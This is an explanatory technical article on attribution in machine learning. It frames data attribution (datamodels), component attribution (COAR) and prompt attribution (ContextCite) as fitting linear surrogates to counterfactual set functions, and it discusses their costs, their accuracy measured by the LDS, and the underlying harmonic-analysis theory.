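# Counterfactual prediction as a common frame for data, component and input attribution

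## What do the three kinds of attribution have in common?

Attribution in machine learning is the task of tracing a model's output back to the things that produced it. A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A learning algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit a collection of training examples, such as labelled photographs or passages of text. After that, the parameters normally stay fixed. When a user supplies a new input, the parts of the model transform it step by step into an output, such as a label, a score or a piece of text. One such run is called a forward pass.

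A model's output depends on its training examples, its internal components and the input. A separate research community studies each dependence. Data attribution scores training examples. Component attribution, a branch of mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering trained networks), scores internal components. Input attribution, usually called feature attribution, scores parts of the input. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that the three problems differ only in what is scored, and that the communities use different terms for much the same techniques.

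Suppose a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, labels a photograph "horse". CIFAR-10 is a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. We can ask which training photographs, which components of the classifier and which parts of the labelled photograph mattered for this label. The training photographs that mattered need not all show horses. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a horse prediction that depended heavily on a cluster of dog pictures with similar silhouettes. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) divided a CIFAR-10 network into 2,306 convolution filters, small pattern detectors that slide across the image, and gave each filter a score. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) cut an image into patches of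 similar neighbouring pixels, greyed out some of them and watched the prediction change.

### One function for three questions

"Mattered" is too vague to compute. All three fields can make it precise by removal: what would the output have been without this thing? Call whatever one removes a unit, let $N$ be the set of all units, and let $K$ be the subset one keeps. Fix the input $x$ and the number one wants to explain. Then each question becomes a function of $K$ alone:

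- $F_{\text{data}}(K)$: train a new model from scratch on only the examples in $K$, run it on $x$, and record the output.
- $F_{\text{comp}}(K)$: take the existing model, ablate every component outside $K$ (override it, for example by setting its parameters to zero), run the model on $x$, and record the output.
- $F_{\text{input}}(K)$: take the existing model, delete or mask every piece of $x$ outside $K$, run the model on what remains, and record the output.

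These are set functions: a set of kept units goes in, and a single number, the counterfactual output, comes out. A computer stores $K$ as a string of ones and zeros, one digit per unit, with 1 for "kept". The coding is the same whether the digits stand for photographs, filters or patches, which is why a procedure written for one kind of unit will at least run on another. (Shah and colleagues label the function by the set they ablate instead of the set they keep. The information is identical.)

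The analyst chooses the size of a unit. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) lists work that scores single training tokens, whole examples, groups of examples and entire datasets. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, a component might be an attention block, one attention head or a single parameter. A piece of a prompt might be a document, a sentence or a word.

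The analyst also has to decide what removal means. For inputs, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines a value function $v(S)$ as the prediction when only the features in $S$ are present, then gives several incompatible meanings of "absent", such as replacing a feature with a fixed reference value or averaging over plausible values. The same question arises for training data when a model's behaviour influences the data it later learns from. If the analyst removes an early experience, they can let the later ones change in response or hold them fixed. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) treats a method for this setting as unspecified until its user has chosen the unit of attribution, what happens to later data, and the quantity to evaluate.

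### What one counterfactual costs

The three functions have a similar form, but $F_{\text{data}}$ takes far more compute to evaluate. Each value of $F_{\text{data}}$ requires a training run, while a value of $F_{\text{comp}}$ or $F_{\text{input}}$ requires only a forward pass.

To attribute predictions to training data, *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) trained 300,000 CIFAR-10 networks, each on a random half of the training set. With heavily optimised code, each network took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, or about 59 processor-days in total for a small network on small images. For components, Shah and colleagues used between 50,000 and 200,000 ablations per prediction, depending on the network, but no training. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which attributes a language model's answer to the sentences in its prompt, needed much less computation.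 In one example, 32 forward passes were enough for prompt material of 98 sentences.

In data attribution, the same pool of retrained networks can be used to explain any prediction, which offsets some of the compute spent on retraining. Ilyas and colleagues used one pool for all 10,000 test images and all 50,000 training images. Prompt ablations, by contrast, apply only to one prompt and one response. However, retraining is noisy. Two runs on the same subset can start from different random parameters and produce different outputs, so Ilyas and colleagues treat $F_{\text{data}}(K)$ as a random variable and model its behaviour across many runs.

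### From a set function to one score per unit

Even at one forward pass per value, nobody can tabulate these functions. Ninety-eight sentences have $2^{98}$ subsets, roughly $3 \times 10^{29}$. An attribution, in the sense that matters here, is a cheap stand-in: a surrogate $\hat F$ that predicts $F(K)$ without anyone carrying out the removal. The usual choice is linear,

$$\hat F(K) = b + \sum_{i \in K} w_i ,$$

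where $b$ is a constant and $w_i$ is the attribution score of unit $i$. To predict the output for a subset, add up the scores of the units in it. The 98-sentence prompt now needs 99 numbers. One can obtain them by regression on a sample of subsets, or by shortcuts that avoid most of the sampling.

That prompt concerned the weather in Antarctica, and the responding model was Llama-3-8B. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted random sets of sentences and plotted the results, the points fell into four clusters, depending on whether both key sentences, only the first, only the second, or neither remained. Deleting both had about the same effect as the two separate deletions added together, which a sum of scores can express. If the two sentences had stated the same fact, deleting either one alone would have changed little, and no two weights would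 have fitted all four clusters.

Nothing guarantees that a deep network will behave linearly. Shah and colleagues say that a linear form misdescribes a network full of non-linear interactions, but they justify using it by how well it predicts, which seems the right justification.

The simplest score needs no regression. The leave-one-out effect of unit $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = F(N) - F(N \setminus \{i\}),$$

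the output with everything in place minus the output with only $i$ missing. (Some authors subtract the other way round, which flips the sign.) If $F$ really is linear, $\Delta_i$ equals $w_i$ exactly. If not, the two can part ways, because $\Delta_i$ describes what happens when everything else is present, while a weight fitted to random subsets reflects removals made alongside many others. The leave-one-out effect also costs one counterfactual per unit. That means 98 forward passes for the Antarctica prompt and 50,000 training runs for CIFAR-10.

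### Which number to explain

So far "the output" has meant a single number. But a classifier produces ten scores and a language model produces text, so the analyst must choose an output function that reduces the result to one number.

The loss is the obvious quantity to attribute, since training already minimises it. For a classifier it is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A lower loss is better, so a unit that helps the prediction gets a negative score, which can confuse people.

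Ilyas and colleagues considered a cruder measure, 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, but rejected it because it discards the model's confidence and because least-squares regression handles yes-or-no targets badly. They chose the correct-class margin, which Shah and colleagues later adopted for components. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for every class, and the margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. It is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong, and its size shows by how much. Suppose the horse photograph gets 6.1 for "horse", 4.0 for "dog" and less for everything else. The margin is 2.1. If some removal changes the logits to 3.0 for "horse" and 4.5 for "dog", the margin falls to −1.5 and the classifier answers "dog".

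For generated text the standard device is the log-probability of a fixed response. The model writes its response $R$ once, with the whole prompt in view. The analyst then deletes some sentences and, without letting the model write anything new, computes the probability it would assign to the same $R$. A language model generates text token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one), so this probability is a product over tokens and its logarithm is a sum:

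$$\log p(R \mid K) = \sum_t \log p(r_t \mid K, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}).$$

Here the prompt always contains the query, and $K$ is the set of sentences left in the prompt. Restricting the sum to the tokens of one sentence in the response gives an attribution for that sentence alone.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit their surrogate to a closely related quantity, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. A sum of scores can easily fall outside the range from 0 to 1 that limits a probability. The transformed quantity can be any real number. For example, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0 and one of 0.99 becomes about 4.6.

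### Checking the predictions

Once attribution means prediction, one can test it by making predictions and looking. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned this into the measure that much of the later work uses, the linear datamodeling score or LDS. Draw $m$ random subsets $K_1, \dots, K_m$, each containing the same fraction $\alpha$ of the units. Compute the true output for every subset. Add up the attribution scores of the units in every subset. Then compare the two lists:

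$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{F(K_j)\big\}_{j=1}^m,\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in K_j} w_i\big\}_{j=1}^m\Big).$$

The symbol $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both lists put the subsets in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

A made-up example has six units, A to F, with scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1.5, and five subsets of three units each.

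| Units kept | Sum of scores | True margin | Rank by sum | Rank by true margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 3.0 | 4.1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C, F | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2 | 3 |
| B, D, E | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3 | 2 |
| C, D, E | 0.0 | 0.3 | 4 | 4 |
| B, E, F | −1.0 | −0.8 | 5 | 5 |

The two orders differ only in the second and third rows. Without ties, Spearman's formula is $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (m(m^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between each row's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 2, so the LDS is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$.

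The LDS depends only on rank order, so it stays at 0.9 if we double every score or add the constant $b$ to every prediction. It is also the same whether responses are measured as probabilities or log-probabilities. For components, Shah and colleagues instead use the Pearson correlation, which also depends on how far apart the values are.

Five subsets are far too few in practice. Park and colleagues find that 100 to 500 retrained models give a stable estimate when the results are averaged over many test examples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply almost the same definition to prompts, deleting sentences instead of training examples. The same check then requires only forward passes, so a user could run it on a single answer before deciding whether to believe the scores.

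### How the three came together

The oldest part of this frame comes from statistics. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) studied essentially the first derivative of an estimator to see how sensitive it is to small changes in the data. In 1977, R. Dennis Cook introduced a measure of how much deleting a single observation changes a fitted regression. Statisticians used both ideas to find data points with an outsized effect on an estimate.

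In machine learning, the removal-and-regression method was first used for input attribution. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which describes an input by the presence or absence of its words or patches, removes random selections of them, and fits a sparse linear model to the resulting predictions, giving more weight to versions close to the original. They applied it to a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out text. LIME showed that one prediction depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. The explanation of that input revealed a flaw in the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

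A year later, Koh and Liang (2017) applied the statisticians' derivative to modern models in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They wanted the leave-one-out effect of a training example but considered retraining for every example "prohibitively slow". Instead, they computed how the trained parameters would shift if one example counted for slightly more in training. Removing one of $n$ examples changes its weight by $-1/n$, so multiplying the derivative by $-1/n$ approximates the change in parameters that retraining would produce. On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the approximation closely matched actual retraining.

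Ilyas and colleagues instead did the retraining in 2022. Their datamodels are linear surrogates for $F_{\text{data}}$, fitted by regression much as LIME fits its surrogates for inputs. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry applied the same method to components in 2024, calling it component modeling, and *ContextCite* applied it to prompts the same year. Mądry is an author of all three papers, Ilyas of the first two and Shah of the last two.

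Shah and colleagues describe LIME as a linear model in input space and datamodeling as a linear model in "dataset space". Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe their method as roughly LIME for generated text, without the extra weight on versions close to the original. They say its estimation differs from that of datamodels only in how it samples the subsets. The likeness between these three methods is therefore poor evidence that separate fields converged on one idea, since one group reused the same approach in each setting. The interesting result is that the approach kept predicting well.

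There is also evidence from outside that group. *ProxySPEX* (2025), from the team around Butler and Kang, applies a single algorithm to input features, CIFAR-10 training images and the attention heads of a language model, looking in each case for units whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues qualify their own analogy, calling a model's use of its prompt "conceptually different" from its use of training examples. They note that pruning a prompt down to its high-scoring sentences resembles selecting training data, but that checking a generated statement against the sentences that led to it has no clear counterpart for training data.

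## How are the predictors learned, and how accurate are they?

Datamodels, component modeling and ContextCite all get their scores by the same procedure. It treats the set function $F$ as a black box and fits the surrogate $\hat F(K) = b + \sum_{i \in K} w_i$ to a sample of its values:

1. Draw $m$ random subsets $K_1, \dots, K_m$ of the units. The inclusion rate $\alpha$ is the probability that a given unit is in the subset.
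2. Carry out each removal and record the counterfactual output, $y_j = F(K_j)$.
3. Choose $b$ and the scores $w_i$ by regression, so that the sums of scores come as close as possible to the recorded outputs.
4. Draw new subsets, carry out those removals as well, and compare the results with the predictions.

Step 2 takes most of the compute. Step 4 is needed because a surrogate has one weight per unit, often tens of thousands in total, so it can fit its own sample closely and still predict badly outside it.

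### From recorded outputs to scores

The regression in step 3 minimises the squared error over the sample, often with a penalty on the size of the scores:

$$\min_{b,\,w}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(b+\sum_{i\in K_j} w_i - y_j\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i |w_i| .$$

This is ordinary least squares when $\lambda = 0$ and the LASSO when $\lambda > 0$. The LASSO adds a penalty proportional to the absolute size of each score. A unit gets a non-zero score only if the score reduces the error by more than the penalty, so many scores are exactly zero. This suits problems in which only a few units matter much.

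A made-up example with two units, A and B, shows how least squares sets the scores. Suppose the output is 1 with neither unit, 3 with A alone, 2 with B alone and 5 with both. The outputs average 4 with A and 1.5 without it, so A's score is 2.5. The same calculation gives B a score of 1.5, and $b$ is 0.75. The surrogate misses each output by 0.25, because no pair of scores fits all four.

Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this. If every subset contains half of the units, the least-squares scores approach the differences between averages, up to a constant factor, as the number of subsets grows. Feldman and Zhang had used such differences in 2020 to estimate the influence of training examples. But with a limited number of subsets, the difference for one photograph also includes the effects of the other photographs that happened to be in its subsets, which adds a lot of noise when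 there are 50,000 photographs.

A comparison on CIFAR-10 shows how much this noise reduces accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues first used differences between averages over 25,000 networks, recording only whether each network classified the test image correctly. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.028 with the actual outputs, which is close to useless. Using 100,000 networks raised the correlation to 0.053. Recording the margin instead of right or wrong raised it to 0.213, and replacing the averages with the LASSO raised it to 0.320.

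Using the margin helps so much because more than 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images were always classified correctly or always incorrectly, whatever subset the network had trained on. Correctness doesn't vary for these images, so a regression cannot use it to learn how the choice of training subset affects the network's output.

### Datamodels

A correlation of 0.320 is far below the one Ilyas and colleagues report in their introduction, where datamodel predictions and actual outputs on unseen subsets have a Pearson correlation above 0.99. Both figures are correct, even though both describe linear surrogates for CIFAR-10.

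They trained a small convolutional network, a ResNet-9, on random subsets of the 50,000 photographs. Besides the 300,000 networks at an inclusion rate of 50%, they trained 600,000 at 75%, 750,000 at 20% and 1.5 million at 10%. The inclusion rate changes the kind of network that the scores describe, because accuracy was 91.8% at a rate of 75% and 71.6% at 10%. They also trained 825,000 networks on satellite photographs from the Functional Map of the World dataset.

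The regression was itself a large computation. At the 50% rate, the table of zeros and ones took up about 60 gigabytes, and Ilyas and colleagues had up to 60,000 regressions to run on it, one for each test image and each training image. Existing LASSO programs ran out of memory or did not finish in reasonable time, so the researchers wrote their own. For each test image, they tried 100 values of $\lambda$, picked the one that predicted best on 50,000 held-out networks, and refitted on all the networks.

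For the accuracy test behind the 0.99, they trained 100 networks on each unseen subset and compared the prediction with the average margin of the 100. The 0.320 apparently comes from comparisons with single networks. The difference matters because two training runs on the same subset give different margins. Write $\bar F(K)$ for the average output over many runs on $K$, and $y$ for the output of one run. The expected squared error on new subsets then splits in two:

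$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat F(K)-y)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat F(K)-\bar F(K))^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar F(K)-y)^2\big].$$

The last term is training noise, which no surrogate can reduce. As an invented example, suppose the average margin has a variance of 1 across subsets, and the margin has a variance of 4 across reruns on the same subset. A perfect surrogate would then have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with the margins of single networks, and of $1/\sqrt{1.04} \approx 0.98$ with margins averaged over 100 networks per subset.

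Pooling all 10,000 test images into one comparison further raises the 0.99. Easy photographs have large margins on almost any subset and hard ones have small margins, and the constant $b$ captures that difference even without the scores. Ilyas and colleagues also plot three randomly chosen images separately and still see a clear linear relation, so pooling alone does not explain the result. But the 0.99 does not measure how accurately a datamodel predicts one retrained network's margin on one image.

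More networks reduce the first term of the error. Ilyas and colleagues plot the average error against the number of networks, with the noise term as the floor. Earlier influence estimates typically used fewer than one network per training image, and they report that the error levels off only with far more. The penalty matters about as much as the number of networks. Without it, 300,000 networks gave a larger error on unseen subsets than 10,000 networks with a well-chosen $\lambda$.

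Removing deliberately chosen photographs is a harder test, because the regression was fitted only to random halves of the training set. For 300 CIFAR-10 test images, Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 training photographs from the full dataset, chosen by datamodel score, and retrained 20 times after each removal. For 100 of the images, they also chose photographs by two gradient-based influence scores or by similarity to the test image, and retrained 10 times. Predicted and actual changes in margin had a rank correlation of 0.98, and of 0.94 for the satellite photographs. These correlations again pool many images and removal sizes. When they removed up to 20% of the dataset, the points scattered more but the correlation remained high. Removing up to 2,560 photographs with a score of zero had a negligible effect, as predicted.

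These results are from 2022, on networks that were small even then. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) fits datamodels to small networks and tests them on the predictions of much larger ones, with up to a billion parameters for CIFAR-10. The photographs that most helped or hurt a given prediction were similar across sizes, which suggests that one can do the retraining on a small network. The paper attributes the limits on its LDS mainly to the methods for estimating datamodels and to the randomness of training.

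In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom remove that randomness by fixing every random choice in training, so that the same data always gives the same network. They then use gradients, with no regression, to compute how the output responds to a small change in the weight of each example. When they dropped 1% of the training data at random, the LDS was close to 1.0, while the older methods they compared often stayed below 0.4. The LDS was lower when they dropped 20%, because the method extends a straight line from the full dataset and the true response curves away from it.

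*MAGIC* is therefore more accurate than datamodels, but it predicts only how one particular network would change if a small part of its training data were removed. It also needs a separate derivative for each test example, whereas datamodels can use the same pool of retrained networks for all of them. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the derivatives for many test examples at once.

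Long training runs are a problem for it too. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) tested the method by retraining models with 86 and 152 million parameters. Over short windows of training, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.99. Over a full run, the derivatives grew by 0.4 to 0.5% with every training step, or roughly 90-fold over a thousand steps, and a quarter of the scores were not finite. Limiting the growth made all the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.217 in one run and 0.168 in another. With 12 subsets per run, chance could easily produce values like these.

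### COAR

For components, $F$ has no training noise: the same network with the same filters switched off gives the same output every time. Shah and colleagues call their version of the recipe COAR, for "component attribution via regression", and they ran it on three image classifiers:

- a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with 2,306 convolution filters as the units and 50,000 ablations
- a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with 22,720 filters and 100,000 ablations
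- a ViT-B/16, a transformer for images, also on ImageNet, with 82,944 rows of weight matrices and 200,000 ablations

Each ablation set a random 10% of the components to zero in the ResNet-18 and 5% in the other two models, so the inclusion rate was 90% or 95%, compared with 50% in the main datamodel experiments. Each ResNet-50 ablation disabled 1,136 filters, and each filter was disabled in about 5,000 of the 100,000 samples. The outputs were again margins. Shah and colleagues describe a plain least-squares regression. With between 2 and 22 samples per component, there was enough data to fit it without a penalty.

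They then ablated new random sets and computed the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual margins for each test image. On the ResNet-50, the correlation averaged 0.65 over images, compared with 0.34 for leave-one-out, the best of four alternatives. Another alternative approximates the leave-one-out effect from gradients, and the remaining two adapt a gradient method for scoring inputs. Those two had low correlations on all three networks.

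COAR leads partly because it was tested on the same kind of ablations it learned from, random 5% ablations. Leave-one-out would be exact for predicting the effect of ablating a single filter. But COAR's lead does not come from using more forward passes. Scoring the ResNet-50's 22,720 filters one at a time takes 22,720 forward passes, and COAR still did better when Shah and colleagues cut its sample to a fifth, or 20,000. On CIFAR-10, cutting the sample to a fifth lowered COAR's correlation from 0.70 to 0.65.

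Accuracy also declines when ablations are larger than those COAR learned from. On the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.74 with 10% of the filters removed to 0.70 with 12.5% and 0.68 with 15%. Shah and colleagues also fitted one set of ResNet-50 scores to 5% ablations and another to 10% ablations. The scores fitted to 5% ablations better predicted the effects of small ablations, while those fitted to 10% were better for large ones.

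The appendix to the paper applies COAR to two language models. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, predicted the next token in synthetic children's stories. Shah and colleagues treated its 64,512 weight vectors as the units and fitted the scores to 200,000 ablations, each removing 2.5% of them. Over 1,000 stories, the average correlation was 0.89 when they removed 1% of the units, 0.85 at 2.5% and 0.83 at 5%. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, answered yes-or-no questions about a passage. They grouped its weight vectors in tens to keep the number of units manageable, which gave 55,552 units, and used 100,000 ablations. The correlations were lower for Phi-2, at 0.66 when they removed 1% or 2.5% of the units and 0.58 at 5%. Because the two runs differ in model, task, unit size and number of ablations, they don't show why Phi-2 was harder to predict.

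No independent study seems to have re-tested these figures for COAR. A later paper, *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024), looks for the parts of an image generator responsible for a given concept, and rejects the same regression because it needs 100,000 to 200,000 evaluations per prediction. It instead scores each component by its weight times the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, which takes one forward and one backward pass. Apart from the sign, this is essentially the gradient-based method that COAR outperformed on image classifiers. The faster score may well be good enough for image generators, but its adoption is little evidence about COAR's accuracy.

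### ContextCite

A prompt has far fewer units than a network. In the question-answering and summarisation datasets that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use, the average prompt length ranges from 32 to 166 sentences across datasets. They keep each sentence with probability 1/2 rather than fixing the size of each subset, so a prompt of 98 sentences keeps 49 on average, with a standard deviation of about five. They then fit a LASSO, with the same $\lambda$ throughout, to predict the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ of the original response, where $p$ is its probability.

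With 32 ablations for 98 sentences, there is about one sample for every three unknown scores, so ordinary least squares has no unique solution. The LASSO can still estimate the scores because few of them are far from zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two, and they found that most statements depended on a handful of sentences, even in long prompts. They cite a known theorem that if $k$ of $d$ sentences matter and each sentence is kept independently with probability 1/2, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to $k \log d$. If $k$ stays fixed, going from 98 sentences to 872, the most in any of their prompts, raises the number of ablations needed by about half, whereas doubling $k$ doubles it.

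They measured accuracy on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. In TyDi QA, the prompt is a whole Wikipedia article and a question about it. Hotpot QA questions require facts from several short documents, and CNN DailyMail has news articles to summarise. Two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, generated the responses, and the scores came from 32, 64, 128 or 256 ablations.

One measure was the LDS. The other was the top-$k$ log-probability drop: delete the $k$ sentences with the highest scores and see how much less probable the original response becomes,

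$$\log p(R \mid N) - \log p(R \mid N \setminus T_k),$$

where $N$ is the full set of sentences and $T_k$ contains the $k$ highest-scoring ones. A larger drop means that the method found sentences the response depended on more heavily. Unlike the LDS, the drop ignores all the other scores.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, the model's attention to each sentence, the size of the gradient, and the similarity in meaning between sentence and response. With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative on both measures, and more ablations improved it further. Attention came close for Llama-3-8B but did badly for Phi-3-mini, so it is not a dependable substitute. A smaller test on Llama-3-70B gave similar results. The LDS was lower on another dataset, where the units were single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because a response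 depends on many words at once, or because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) has since repeated the comparison with other methods, on Llama-3-8B and the newer Qwen3-8B. ContextCite again had the highest LDS for both models on two question-answering datasets, MS MARCO and Natural Questions. But AttriBot, a method built on leave-one-out effects, had the largest drop from deleting the single top sentence. This is as expected, since exact leave-one-out by definition finds the sentence with the largest individual effect.

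*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) found that ContextCite scores were unstable when it ran the official code on six-page documents split into blocks of text. Scores from 64 ablations and scores from 128 had a rank correlation of only 0.46. The average overlap between their top three blocks, measured as shared blocks divided by distinct blocks, was 0.38. This measure is 0.5 when two lists of three share two blocks and 0.2 when they share one. Some of the regressions also produced convergence warnings. Of the 69 test items, 25 contained copies of the key fact, which may account for part of the instability.

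A predictor can be accurate even when its scores are unstable. If two blocks contain the answer and forty have no effect, the order of the forty is noise and barely affects the predicted output. But someone deciding which passages to check will look at the top of the list, which should not depend this much on whether 64 or 128 ablations were used.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) extends the recipe from the prompt to the steps that a language model writes before it answers. The method intervenes on pieces of the prompt and on earlier steps, and fits a separate regression for each later step. All of the regressions share the same forward passes, so the number of passes grows only in proportion to the number of prompt pieces and steps.

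### Three results side by side

The table sets out the main experiments.

| | Datamodels | COAR | ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | training photograph | convolution filter or row of a weight matrix | sentence in the prompt |
| Number of units | 50,000 (CIFAR-10) | 2,306; 22,720; 82,944 | 32 to 166 on average, by dataset |
| Removal | retrain without it | set its parameters to zero | delete it from the prompt |
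| Cost per sample | one training run (17 seconds on one graphics processor) | one forward pass | one forward pass |
| Number of samples | 300,000, shared by all test images | 50,000; 100,000; 200,000 per prediction | 32 to 256 per response |
| Inclusion rate | 50% (also 10, 20 and 75%) | 90% (ResNet-18), 95% (ResNet-50, ViT-B/16) | 50% |
| Output function | correct-class margin | correct-class margin | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ of the original response |
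| Accuracy on unseen subsets | Pearson above 0.99 with 100-run averages, pooled over images; Spearman 0.320 per image with 100,000 networks | Pearson per image: 0.74 (ResNet-18), 0.65 (ResNet-50) | LDS at or above that of four alternatives, shown in graphs |

The values in the last row can't be compared directly across columns, so they don't show that training data is the easiest of the three to attribute. Even within the datamodel column, the same kind of surrogate on the same dataset has one value above 0.99 and another of 0.320. Most of that gap probably comes from averaging over training runs and pooling over images. COAR's figures involve no pooling and no training noise. If Shah and colleagues had pooled the points from all their test images, their correlations would very likely have been higher.

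The removals differ in size too. A datamodel predicts the effect of removing half the training data, ContextCite half the prompt, and COAR a twentieth or a tenth of the network. A correlation also depends on how much the outputs vary between subsets, and Pearson and Spearman correlations can differ on the same data.

Even with the same method and measure, a score can be higher because the model is easier to predict. On CIFAR-10, COAR scored 0.85 for a one-layer network that classifies only 56% of test images correctly, and 0.65 for a transformer that classifies 83% correctly.

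## What do the scores measure?

Datamodels, COAR and ContextCite all fit a sum of scores to a function that usually isn't a sum, so it is unclear what a single score measures. A photograph's score, for example, might be its effect when every other photograph is present, its effect when half of them are missing, or only the number that minimizes the regression error. Splitting the set function into the effects of single units and the effects of units acting together gives an exact answer.

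### Single terms, pair terms and higher terms

Let $x_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ is in the kept set $K$ and 0 otherwise. From here on, $p$ is the inclusion rate, earlier written $\alpha$, and $q = 1-p$ is the probability that a random subset lacks a given unit.

One formula reproduces all four outputs of the previous section's two-unit example (1 with neither unit, 3 with A alone, 2 with B alone and 5 with both):

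$$F(K) = 1 + 2x_A + x_B + x_A x_B .$$

The constant is the output with nothing kept, and the next two terms are the effects of keeping A or B alone. The pair term adds 1 when both are kept, because together they raise the output by 4 rather than by 3, the sum of their separate effects.

Every set function has a formula like this. With $n$ units there are $2^n$ subsets, so a formula with one coefficient per subset has just enough coefficients to match all $2^n$ outputs. With three units, for example, it has a constant, three single terms, three pair terms and one triple term.

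A's coefficient in this formula is its effect when B is absent. But a random subset usually contains many other units, so it is more useful to measure each $x_i$ from its average value, $p$. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, write the expansion as

$$F(K)=\sum_{T\subseteq N} I_T\prod_{i\in T}(x_i-p),$$

with one number $I_T$ for each group of units $T$. At $p = 1/2$ the example becomes

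$$F(K) = 2.75 + 2.5\,(x_A-\tfrac12) + 1.5\,(x_B-\tfrac12) + (x_A-\tfrac12)(x_B-\tfrac12).$$

The function is the same, but its single-unit coefficients are now the least-squares scores, 2.5 and 1.5. The pair term, which is always 0.25 or −0.25, is the surrogate's error.

### What the regression recovers

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, prove that this holds in general. Suppose each random subset includes every unit independently with probability $p$, and there are enough subsets that sampling error disappears. Without a penalty, the best linear surrogate then has the scores

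$$w_i = I_{\{i\}} = \mathbb{E}\big[F(K\cup\{i\})-F(K\setminus\{i\})\big].$$

Each score is the unit's average effect over random subsets of the other units. The expected squared error that remains is

$$\sum_{|T|\ge 2} I_T^2\,(pq)^{|T|},$$

the total squared weight of the pair terms and everything above them.

The proof is a case of orthogonal projection. Under independent sampling, $x_i - p$ averages to zero and has variance $pq$. Take the products for two different groups of units and multiply them. At least one unit belongs to only one of the groups, and its factor averages to zero independently of the rest, so the whole product averages to zero. The terms therefore behave like perpendicular directions in space, and their squared lengths add up as in Pythagoras's theorem. If we write the surrogate as $c + \sum_i w_i (x_i - p)$, its expected squared error is

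$$(I_\emptyset-c)^2+pq\sum_i (I_{\{i\}}-w_i)^2+\sum_{|T|\ge 2} I_T^2\,(pq)^{|T|}.$$

The choice of $c$ and $w_i$ affects only the first two parts. Setting $w_i = I_{\{i\}}$ and $c = I_\emptyset$ makes both zero.

The result of Ilyas and colleagues on differences between averages is the $p = 1/2$ case of a general result that game theorists found earlier, for voters or firms instead of photographs. Marichal and Mathonet credit the $p = 1/2$ case to Hammer and Holzman (1992) and give a version in which each unit can have a different inclusion rate.

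The proof requires only a set function and independent sampling. It doesn't depend on training or neural networks, so it applies equally to setting filters to zero and deleting sentences from a prompt. For training data, $F$ has to be the average over many training runs. The theorem applies exactly to ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al.), which samples sentences independently.

Datamodels and COAR fit it only approximately, since their subsets have a fixed size. If one unit is in, the others are slightly less likely to be in, though for the 2,306 filters of the CIFAR-10 network the correlation between any two is only about −0.0004. The fixed size also means that a subset with unit $i$ has one fewer of the other units than a subset without it, so the comparison gives the effect of $i$ relative to the average other unit. This leaves the ranking of the units unchanged, but the scores are determined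 only up to a constant, because adding the same constant to all of them can be offset by changing $b$.

Saunshi and colleagues show that, in the same limit of many subsets, a LASSO penalty moves every score towards zero by $\lambda/(2pq)$, in the notation used here, and sets scores of smaller magnitude to exactly zero. A group of units with a large joint effect can therefore all receive scores of zero if each member's average effect is small.

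The theorem also helps interpret the correlations in the previous section. The square of the Pearson correlation between a linear prediction and the true output can't exceed the share of the output's variance that the best linear surrogate explains. COAR's correlation of 0.65 on the ResNet-50 implies that single-filter terms account for at least 42% of the variance on average. Higher-order terms and estimation error make up the other 58%, in unknown proportions.

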